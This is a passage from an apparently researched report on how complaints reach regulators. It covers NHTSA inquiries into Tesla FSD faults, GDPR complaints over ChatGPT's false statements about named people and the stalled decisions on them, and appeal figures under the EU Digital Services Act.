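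Another 18 complaints, two company crash reports and two media reports described wrong-way driving. Further reports described cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. Some complaints described more than one of these faults.

Drivers using FSD are supposed to catch its mistakes, so NHTSA asked both whether the car broke traffic law and whether it did so with too little warning for an attentive driver to step in. The drivers' accounts are useful even without technical data because they describe what warning the driver got. Several drivers said they got none.

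By 3 December the count had reached 80: 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Publicity about the inquiry probably prompted some of the 18 extra complaints in eight weeks, although staff may also have found older ones. Owners kept reporting the behaviour. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (2026), a copy of a complaint filed on 7 January 2026, describes a Model Y that stopped at a red light and then accelerated towards moving cross traffic until the driver stamped on the brake.

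### How long NHTSA took to act

NHTSA's list of the 44 complaints gives their numbers but not their dates. Because the numbers rise over time, a complaint with a known date shows that those with lower numbers were filed no later than that date.

*NHTSA Complaint #11614689*, one of the earlier complaints on the list, came from the Maryland owner of a 2019 Model 3. The owner wrote that FSD missed every stop sign and traffic light on the drive home, and that only emergency braking prevented a collision with cross traffic. The owner reported switching the system back on to check, and said the car tried to run several more. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11631682* (2024) is a copy of a complaint with a higher number, filed on 19 December 2024. The Maryland complaint was therefore filed before that date, so at least 292 days passed before the first action.

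The actual wait was probably longer. Two red-light complaints on the list have dates. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025) is from 30 March 2025, and vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345* (2025) is from 2 June 2025. Complaint numbers rose by about 200 a day between them. At that rate, the Maryland complaint dates from around late September 2024, a little over a year before the inquiry. Four complaints on the list have lower numbers, the lowest probably from about May 2024, so the wait was even longer if any of them also concerned red lights.

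The problem was public before NHTSA opened its investigation. OECD's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving System Fails to Stop at Red Lights* (2024), an AI-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes owners posting videos of cars running red lights. It is dated 29 August 2024, 404 days before the investigation opened. Briefly's *Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation* describes 2024 road tests by the firm AMCI Testing, in which FSD ignored a red light and crossed into oncoming traffic. The testers had to intervene more than 75 times in 1,000 miles.

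Tesla may also have known about the problem. A Texas owner wrote in *NHTSA Complaint #11636606* that since March 2024 the car had treated traffic lights as four-way stops, stopping and then driving on regardless of the colour. According to the owner, Tesla denied any fault until October 2024, when a manager called it a known issue with no available fix. TribLive quoted a Houston driver who made a similar complaint to NHTSA in 2024 and accused Tesla of refusing to acknowledge the problem.

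Reports of wrong-lane driving go back further, to at least November 2021, when an owner reported that a Model Y using FSD had turned left into the wrong lane in Brea, California, and been hit by another vehicle. Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating first report of Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crash* reported that the agency contacted Tesla and looked into the complaint informally. NHTSA therefore reacted at once, if that counts as an official step, but its formal inquiry into this kind of driving came almost four years later. *NHTSA Complaint #11526624*, which dates from about mid-2023 judging by its number, describes in one sentence a left turn into oncoming traffic that injured two people. It is not among the 44 complaints that NHTSA listed.

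Some of this delay comes from relying on owners' complaints. About 200 arrive each day, covering all makes and faults, so a single report of a missed red light does not stand out. Staff can act only once enough owners have had the same problem and reported it.

### What Tesla had to hand over

Once an inquiry is open, NHTSA can demand records that no owner could get. In its letter of 3 December 2025, the agency asked Tesla how many miles its customers had driven with FSD switched on, which would allow staff to work out how often the fault occurs. It also asked for every related complaint, claim and lawsuit that Tesla knew of. For each crash, it wanted a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, of what the software detected, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver, and how the driver reacted. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have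 prevented each crash. If Tesla had changed the software in response to the problem but did not intend to file a recall, it had to give its technical or legal grounds.

Tesla therefore has a duty to answer on this route too, but it must give its answer to NHTSA. The 62 owners whose complaints prompted the questions have no individual right to a reply.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla said its keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records, and it still had 8,313 to check by hand at about 300 a day. It was also answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February. Tesla expected to need more time after that, because it could process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions, and the 80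 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks. In early March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to answer the questions about its internal tests and software changes. It granted another extension on 20 March, when the inquiry was five months old and still at the preliminary stage.

### Crash reports and their gaps

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes on publicly accessible roads in which automated driving or driver assistance was in use. These reports can start an inquiry even if no owner has complained.

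NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software that the agency opened on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports from the company. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, but no owner complaints. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. Owners may not have complained because a driver cannot see that the software has failed to detect a degraded view, as they could see a car running a red light.

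The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, and Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reports that it covers 3.2 million cars. Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because of limits in how it labels its data, and NHTSA has a separate inquiry into gaps in the company's crash reporting.

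Complaints can fill some of the gaps in crash reporting. Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move an empty car by phone app, mostly in car parks and on private property. Tesla had reported no crashes involving the feature under the order, which covers only publicly accessible roads. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) records that the agency opened an inquiry on 6 January 2025 with one complaint and at least three media reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles. Staff also had 12 complaints about similar crashes with the feature's predecessor. This was little evidence for an inquiry covering nearly 2.6 million cars.

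NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, 17 from owners' complaints and 142 found later in Tesla's records, with no injuries. Tesla released its first two software updates nine days after the inquiry opened and four more by November 2025. They improved the detection of moving gates and of blocked cameras, such as those covered in snow. On 3 April 2026 NHTSA closed the inquiry because incidents were rare and minor, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Tesla may have already planned some of the updates, so the inquiry may not have prompted all of them.

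The public sees much less of the crash reports than NHTSA does. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash that killed a school board member. Tesla had told the agency that driver assistance was on, but the published record was redacted. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and the same difficulty with redacted records. Outsiders looking for a pattern therefore have to rely on owners' complaints, which are public but less technically detailed.

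### Were the petitions simply weaker?

The FSD complaints had stronger evidence than the door and pedal petitions. NHTSA opened the FSD inquiry with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, while its file on the door petition had one crash and one injury. Clouse also relied on a standard that did not contain the rule he needed. The pedal petition failed after NHTSA had looked at data from both Tesla and Lakafossis, which suggests that its main claim lacked support. The FSD reports would probably still have done best if everyone had used the same procedure.

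This explanation works less well for the doors. NHTSA has received more than 140 complaints since 2018 about Tesla doors that stuck, failed to open or otherwise malfunctioned, according to an East Bay Times article summarised by Piedmont Exedra (2026). In September 2025, two months before Clouse wrote, the agency opened an inquiry into the doors of some Model Y cars after reports of children stuck inside when a battery died. A Bloomberg analysis reported by Fortune (2025) found that at least 15 people had died over a decade in burning Teslas whose doors occupants or rescuers could not open. Not all of these cases involve a hidden interior release, but they make Clouse's complaint look much less isolated.

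In August 2026, a month after NHTSA denied Clouse's petition, Tesla began a recall of nearly 3 million cars in China. The Chinese regulator's objection was similar to his. Electrek reported that the regulator found the interior release hard to identify and operate because its colour closely matches the surrounding trim. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) reported that Tesla would update the cars' software to lower the windows automatically after an accident. The recall shows that a safety regulator could consider the same part worth recalling, but because China's regulator applies different rules, it does not show that NHTSA misapplied American law.

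Some of the difference comes from how the two routes gather evidence. Clouse named one model from one year, and NHTSA counted complaints about that model and year. For the drivers who complained about FSD, NHTSA staff defined the problem, grouping complaints from different models and software versions and extending the inquiry to related faults, including how FSD behaves at railway crossings. Petitioners who define the problem too narrowly may exclude reports that would support them.

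Complaints also have an advantage in timing, because they can sit in the database until others arrive. The Maryland owner's account became useful once staff could compare it with crash reports of the same behaviour. NHTSA is supposed to decide on a petition within 120 days using whatever evidence exists, and if there is little, it will probably deny the petition. The agency's long delays weaken this point, although the extra time did not help either petitioner.

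Two denied petitions and three inquiries are too few to give a success rate for either route, and the inquiries reflect only the complaints that succeeded. NHTSA receives about 200 complaints a day, or 73,000 a year, and most of them cannot lead to an investigation. Owners whose complaints lead nowhere never find out why, but Clouse learned from the refusal that the federal standard has no rule on labelling door releases, which is useful to anyone commenting on the new one.

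NHTSA does not have to answer each complaint, so this channel can handle more of them than a petition system could. Staff still have to recognise which complaints describe the same fault. For example, the Maryland owner's complaint about missed traffic lights is filed under adaptive cruise control, and two of the other red-light complaints are filed under the electrical system.

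## Privacy complaints about ChatGPT in Europe

Unlike car owners who complain to NHTSA, people who complain to a European privacy regulator have a right to a reply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also entitles them to an answer from the company. Three people have tried to use these rights after ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produced false information about them. The first complained in August 2023, and no regulator appears to have ruled on any of the cases.

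### Two duties to answer

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company what personal data it holds about them, where the data came from and who has received it. Article 16 lets people have mistakes corrected. The company has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain.

Complaints go to a data protection authority, usually the one in the complainant's own country. The authority has to investigate as far as the case warrants. If it does not handle the complaint, or does not report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court under Article 78 of the GDPR.

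The GDPR sets no date by which an authority must decide a complaint. Its three-month limit covers only the progress report, so an authority can meet it by writing that it is still investigating. On paper, the duty to answer is still stronger than most, since it combines deadlines, reasons and access to a judge.

### Three complaints

In March 2023 Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish cybersecurity and privacy researcher, asked OpenAI to correct a biography of him that ChatGPT had generated and to tell him what data the company held about him. The biography gave the wrong title and date for one of his articles, and another ChatGPT answer credited him with articles he had not written.

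In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski (2023), described how OpenAI responded to his client's request. OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had stopped ChatGPT from answering questions that contained Olejnik's name. On 18 April it wrote that it could not change the text he had flagged, and offered blocking such answers as an option. It sent a standard document about its use of data, then contradicted itself on whether it makes automated decisions about people, which it later corrected. Its last reply came on 7 June. Olejnik wrote in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that he never received a comprehensible explanation of what data OpenAI had and how it had obtained them.

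Olejnik complained to UODO, the Polish data protection authority, on 29 August 2023, 155 days after his first email. One argument in the complaint is weak. ChatGPT had stated that Olejnik was male and, when he asked how it knew, described checking photos and biographies. Gawronski presented this as how the system had reached its answer, but a chatbot generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are poor evidence of how it works. The correspondence with OpenAI supports the complaint much better.

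The authority, UODO, had taken up the case by the time it published *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023), 22 days after the filing. In that statement, its president at the time, Jan Nowak, promised to ask OpenAI a number of questions. The office expected a difficult case because the company was outside the EU and the technology was new. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (May 2025), Newman reported that the authority's president expected a ruling within weeks.

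No ruling has become public since. In a January 2026 interview, *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych* (Witowski, 2026), Nowak's successor, Mirosław Wróblewski, was asked about the main cases of his first two years and did not mention ChatGPT. He conceded that neither the Polish state nor his office could keep up with new technology. In July, Skowron (2026) wrote in *RODO zabija rozwój AI?* that UODO had been failing for three years to cope with algorithms' errors. The authority may have closed the case quietly, but it would probably have announced a decision about such a well-known product.

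The second complaint came from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the chatbot repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, and disclosed nothing about the data it used, their sources or their recipients. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, that he was the public figure. A wrong birthday does little harm, but it made a good test case because nobody could dispute the right answer.

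The third complaint concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The false story included his real home town and the right number and sex of his children. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it.

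OpenAI's addition of web search had already stopped ChatGPT from producing the story by the time noyb complained on Holmen's behalf, so the complaint cannot have caused the improvement. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an earlier version of the product (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

| Complainant | Authority and filing date | What OpenAI would have to do | Known decision |
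|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik | Poland, 29 August 2023 | Disclose his data, correct the errors, hand over its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks | None |
| Schrems | Austria, 29 April 2024 | Answer his request for data, bring its data use into line with the GDPR, pay a fine | None by March 2026 |
| Holmen | Norway, 20 March 2025 | Delete the false story, adjust the model to remove inaccurate results, pay a fine | None by March 2026 |

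The dates in the last column come from the Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which found that Italy's authority was the only one in Europe to have issued a final decision on ChatGPT.

### Why OpenAI could not simply correct the text

A conventional database stores a person's date of birth in one place, where a clerk can correct it, but a language model has no such entry. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The model then writes an answer by predicting one word after another. If the training text contained little about a person's birthday, the model may still produce a date, because a date usually comes next in a sentence about when someone was born. A wrong date may never have appeared in the training text, in which case there is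 no false record to delete.

ChatGPT can also make false statements based on accurate text. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a former court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it had mixed him up with the cases he wrote about. This could have happened even if every article about those trials was correct.

OpenAI could retrain the model without certain texts, but this is expensive, and the new model might make a different mistake about the same person. Researchers have found ways to edit single facts in a trained model, but an edit may fail when someone words the question differently, and it can change other answers. Companies therefore usually control the system's output instead. A filter can stop ChatGPT from producing a particular name, and web search can give it current pages so that it relies less on its trained parameters.

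OpenAI offered to filter out everything about Olejnik and Schrems, including what was true. Olejnik called the offer "an obvious misunderstanding", because he had asked for accurate information. A researcher whose work depends on being found loses a lot by disappearing from a popular search tool. But for Holmen, who is not a public figure, a filter would have dealt with most of the danger. Even noyb accepts that the damage may be smaller when a company does not show the false data to anyone.

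Regulators disagree about whether the law requires anything more. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, the authorities in Hamburg and Denmark consider that language models contain no personal data, partly because they do not store texts in their original form. If that is right, the duty to correct applies only to what the chatbot produces, and a reliable filter or search function could satisfy it. noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as well as data in its output, and that Holmen cannot be sure the false story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said the question should be decided separately for each model.

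The Hamburg view is practical because it requires something companies can do. Its drawback is that people have to keep testing the chatbot, because a filter can fail and the next version may behave differently. The dispute also matters less for the right to see one's data. A company can search the text it collected for training even if it cannot read the model's parameters, so OpenAI's technical explanation for not correcting a statement does not excuse a vague answer about its sources. Olejnik's complaint adds that OpenAI should have told him when it acquired his data in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

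The Polish authority has found it easier to act against a company when there was something specific to remove. Wróblewski told Witowski that he had banned Meta from showing fraudulent advertisements with the images of two people. Meta challenged the ban but withdrew its appeals after losing four times in court. An authority can check whether an advertisement has been taken down, but it would be much harder to check whether OpenAI had corrected a fact inside ChatGPT. Wróblewski was unsure even about the tool that Meta later introduced for reporting scam advertisements.

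### The move to Ireland

Under a GDPR procedure called the *one-stop shop*, a company deals mostly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU office. That authority leads cases from across the EU, which spares the company 27 separate investigations with conflicting results. It also means that the Irish authority can end up handling a complaint made in Austria.

OpenAI already had a unit in Ireland when Olejnik complained. Gawronski argued that this did not matter because people in the United States made the decisions about ChatGPT. He relied on a 2019 French ruling, in which the privacy regulator fined Google directly because Google's Irish office had no power over the relevant decisions. On this reasoning, any national authority could act against OpenAI.

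In February 2024, two months before Schrems complained, OpenAI set up a new company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and made Ireland its main establishment in the EU. noyb expected the authorities to handle his case through EU cooperation. A task force of European regulators on ChatGPT noted in May 2024 that authorities should transfer pending cases to the lead authority if the alleged violation was continuing. Cross-Border Data Forum suggested that this absorbed or froze several national investigations. After a transfer, an authority can keep only the part of a case about the past. ChatGPT's errors about Olejnik began before the move, but a failure to correct them could count as a continuing violation.

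The Polish authority seems not to have dropped its case immediately, since its president was still promising a decision 15 months after the move to Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum describes a call soon after the Italian fine in which a representative of another country's regulator also said its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. No decision followed. The move to Ireland is a plausible reason, but the authorities have not explained the delay, and disagreement about the law or a shortage of staff could also have caused it.

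### Italy acted without a complaint

The quickest official response came from the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, which opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March 2023, three days after Olejnik first wrote to OpenAI and four months after ChatGPT's launch, it temporarily restricted the service. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models, that the data were inaccurate, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Within weeks it published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training, introduced an age check and restored the service.

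The Garante took another 19 months to reach its final decision. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, giving people too little information, failing to notify it properly of a data breach in March 2023, and lacking age verification. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign on radio and television, in print and online.

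The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court did not publish its reasons with the ruling, and the Garante said the next day that it could not yet judge whether to appeal. If the judges thought the fine was too high, the findings about OpenAI's conduct might survive in a new decision. If they rejected the findings, Europe has no valid ruling on how the GDPR applies to ChatGPT's launch. A week before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law. The Italian case may be similar, but it involves a different country and different facts.

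OpenAI changed its product because it risked losing a market, not because of the fine. The Garante could make that threat at once, without proving its case in court. Cross-Border Data Forum also credits regulators with further steps, including OpenAI's European office in Ireland and a separate privacy policy for Europe, and doubts that the company would have taken them voluntarily. That goes too far for the Irish office, since a company has a good reason to open one if it wants to deal with a single regulator instead of 27.

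Ireland's Data Protection Commission, now the lead authority for OpenAI, has also got results without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. The commission also got X to stop using posts to train its Grok chatbot by going to court.

Negotiation of this kind works best for things a company can change for everyone, such as a notice or an opt-out form. It has done less for individuals who want a particular false statement corrected. It also produces no ruling that others can rely on, so the next person ChatGPT describes falsely will still not know whether a name filter is a lawful response to a correction request, and OpenAI's competitors have no decision to follow.

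### Complaints through campaign groups

Article 80 of the GDPR allows people to have a non-profit group complain for them, as Schrems and Holmen did. Olejnik is a specialist in the field, and his law firm took the case for free. Most people don't have these advantages, so an organisation like noyb may be their only realistic way to bring a technically difficult complaint.

Some regulators suspected that groups were using individuals as a pretext. noyb had written software that scanned websites for cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, and drafted standard complaints about banners noyb considered unlawful. noyb filed hundreds of these complaints, including one about VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. The group lodged that complaint in Austria, and the case passed to the Belgian authority. The authority found that noyb had chosen the websites first and then got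 people, including its own staff, to visit them and serve as complainants. It dismissed the case as an abuse of the right to complain.

Austria's authority disagreed with the dismissal, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which can settle disagreements between national authorities. In Binding Decision 1/2026, published on 14 July 2026, the Board told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits. It held that an authority must prove abuse before rejecting a complaint, and should consider the aims of the individual and the group together. It found too little evidence that noyb had pursued its own interests instead of the complainant's. The Board did not decide whether VRT's cookie banner was lawful.

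McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) criticises the decision on behalf of business, arguing that any activist group can now copy noyb's method and that companies will struggle to have such complaints dismissed even when the group is plainly behind them. The firm is right about the incentive, because software lets a group write its hundredth complaint with almost no effort. But the objection is weaker for the ChatGPT cases. Holmen's grievance did not depend on noyb, since a chatbot's mistake about someone exists whether or not a campaign group points it out. The Schrems complaint is closer to the Belgian authority's concern because noyb's founder was also its client, but ChatGPT did get his date of birth wrong.

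The Board's ruling means that an authority cannot reduce its workload by assuming that organised complaints are abusive, but it does not give the authority more staff. In Poland, UODO's *Report on the activities of the President* (2026) records 12,827 complaints in 2025, up 59% from 8,056 the year before. The authority issued 2,020 decisions on individual complaints that year, about one for every six received. Many cases end without a formal decision, and UODO (2026) reports that it closes nearly 6,000 cases a year. Even if all of those were complaints, they would amount to less than half of the 2025 intake. A recent reorganisation should help the office handle more.

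Most of the complaints concern everyday matters such as video surveillance, debt collection and letters sent to the wrong person. Staff can resolve many of these from documents, but to handle a complaint about ChatGPT they have to understand a new technology and question a foreign company about it. An office that has to answer everyone may reasonably deal with the easier cases first, so the hard ones wait longest.

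### Deadlines for cross-border cases

To limit these delays, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that sets deadlines for GDPR cases involving more than one country. From April 2027, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 under a simpler procedure for straightforward cases. The lead authority can add up to 12 months if a case is complex.

The 27-month maximum gives a rough idea of how slow the existing cases are. Olejnik's complaint passed that age in November 2025 and Schrems's in July 2026. Holmen's, at 20 months, would need the extension. The comparison is inexact because the new time limit does not run from the day someone files a complaint. Olejnik's complaint will be more than three and a half years old when the rules apply.

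The same regulation lets an authority close a case early if the company has ended the violation and the complainant does not object. This could help people who only want a mistake corrected, and it would save staff time. In Holmen's case, OpenAI could say that ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story. If noyb objected that the false information may still be in the model, the authority would have to decide the question regulators have so far left open.

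## User complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the GDPR, people unhappy with a company's answer can complain to a regulator, which must examine each complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms that took full effect in February 2024, leaves most of that work to the platforms. Users can complain to the company, ask an independent body to review its decision, and go to a regulator if the company appears to be breaking the law. They contested 165 million decisions with the platforms in two years, far more than the other channels described so far could handle. But there is little sign that these complaints drew attention to the problem in the DSA's best-known AI case, which concerns sexualised images of real people made by Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X.

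### One user's route through the law

Suppose a woman in France finds a sexualised picture of herself on a large social network. A stranger used an AI tool to make it from one of her holiday photographs.

A user can start by sending the platform a notice under Article 16. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, a notice contains a link to the item, an explanation of why it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The platform must confirm receipt and tell the user its decision "without undue delay", though the text sets no number of days. It must also tell the user if software handled the notice. A clear notice can make the platform liable for leaving an obviously illegal item online, because the platform then knows about it.

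If the platform refuses to remove the picture, it must tell her how to contest the refusal, but it doesn't have to explain it at this stage. The stranger would get more information if the platform removed the picture, because Article 17 entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform removes their posts. The statement must include the facts, the rule the platform applied, and any use of software in finding the post or deciding about it.

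Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to appeal a platform's decision internally, free of charge. The platform must give reasons for its decision on the appeal, and it must reverse the original decision if the appeal contains sufficient grounds. It may not rely on software alone to decide appeals, and qualified staff must supervise. According to commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, this seems to let staff oversee the process without examining every appeal.

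If a user's appeal to the platform fails, she can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies for independence and expertise. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports nine of them in eight countries. The wording of Article 21 suggests she could also go to one directly, without an internal appeal. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. She can also sue the platform at any point.

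Finally, she can complain to her country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the DSA. Under the provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 53 Right to lodge a complaint*, she must allege that the company has infringed the DSA, so one wrong decision about one picture may not be enough. The coordinator assesses the complaint and can pass it to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many large platforms is Ireland. Coordinators can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines on companies based in their own country. The European Commission enforces the heaviest duties on "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU.

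| Step | Who answers | Time limit for the answer | Force of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | The platform | "Without undue delay" | The platform decides for itself |
| Internal appeal (Article 20) | The platform, with staff supervising | "Without undue delay" | The platform must reverse its decision if the appeal gives sufficient grounds |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | A certified independent body | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Not binding |
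| Complaint to the regulator (Article 53) | The Digital Services Coordinator | None | Can lead to orders and fines, but need not settle the user's own dispute |

Notices, internal appeals and out-of-court disputes all concern particular posts or accounts. The woman could use them to challenge the picture, but only a complaint under Article 53 would let her object to how the platform built or released the tool that made it.

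### Millions of appeals to the platforms

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Most of these disputes have little to do with public law, since 99% of the platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

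The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for those six months. Of the 45.3 million internal appeals whose outcomes platforms disclosed, 17.7 million (39.1%) led to a full or partial reversal. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million appeals, YouTube in 9.6% of 7 million, and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5% of about 515,000. The overall rate excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose how many succeeded.

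The reversal rate covers only contested decisions, so it does not measure how often platforms make mistakes. Even a reversed decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, as when a seller on a shopping site wins by sending a missing document. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that its users file weaker appeals, or that it is less willing to reverse its decisions. YouTube also accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that very large platforms imposed on users for filing manifestly unfounded complaints. Article 23 requires a platform to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file such complaints, after a warning and for a limited period. The companies supplied all of these figures, and they do not all count complaints in the same way.

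The large number of appeals does not by itself mean that software has to decide them. If an employee spent two minutes on each, 45.3 million appeals would take about 1.5 million hours, or the work of roughly 1,700 full-time staff for half a year. That is expensive, but some of the richest companies in the world would be paying for it. Some appeals, especially those about whole accounts, would take much longer.

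A platform can also keep the number of complaints down by making it awkward to complain. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did this. Reporting illegal content took between 11 and 20 clicks, and users who appealed against a suspension could not attach evidence, such as proof that a page belonged to them. On 30 November 2026 Meta avoided a possible fine by making binding commitments, which it has four months to carry out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks and choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and people who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three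 files.

The commitments cover how people complain but not how Meta makes its decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in the German article *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that the Commission does not regard closing this part of the case as a finding that Meta now complies. Ströbele Romero also quoted Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over half of them from EU countries. Account holders told the group that their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

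Few users take a dispute beyond the platform's internal appeal. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal appeals that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and went against the platform in 85.5% of them. Maynard suggested that only the stronger cases may get that far, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves. But the dispute bodies' records suggest that platforms often lose because they do not send the evidence.

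### A year at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the nine certified bodies, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff ask whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of March it had decided 10,285 of them, taking 65 days on average.

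| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 11.6% | 41% |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 16.7% | 59% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 71.7% | Not reviewed |

A default decision is a ruling for the user made because the platform did not supply the material needed to judge the case. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and can issue a default decision if it has heard nothing after 30 days. If the disputed post is still online, staff can follow the user's link and judge it themselves. Because of default decisions, users won 9,092 of the 10,285 cases decided (88%), but in most of those cases nobody at the centre had seen what the platform objected to. When staff did see it, users won 59% of cases.

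Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre started accepting these disputes in the summer of 2025 and received more than 5,000 eligible ones, but by the end of March it had been able to review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, although the user has given all the details the platforms asked for, and sometimes send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Some have argued that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21, but the centre rejects this argument.

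The 59% figure also depends on which cases the centre could review. More than 2,100 of the 2,907 reviewed cases concerned posts that someone wanted removed, and the centre sided with the complainant in 63% of those. Users won 52% of the reviewed cases about their own deleted posts and 35% of those about suspended accounts. If the default cases had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same type, users would have won a little under half of all decisions. This estimate is rough because platforms may have sent evidence mainly in the cases they expected to win.

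A platform that sends the centre nothing loses the dispute by default and owes the fee, but it may ignore the ruling and keep the account closed. The centre says that frustrated users write to it about this every week. US credit reporting rules similarly favour the person who disputes an entry when the bureau cannot verify it, but the bureau must then delete or correct the entry.

### Whether platforms carried out the rulings

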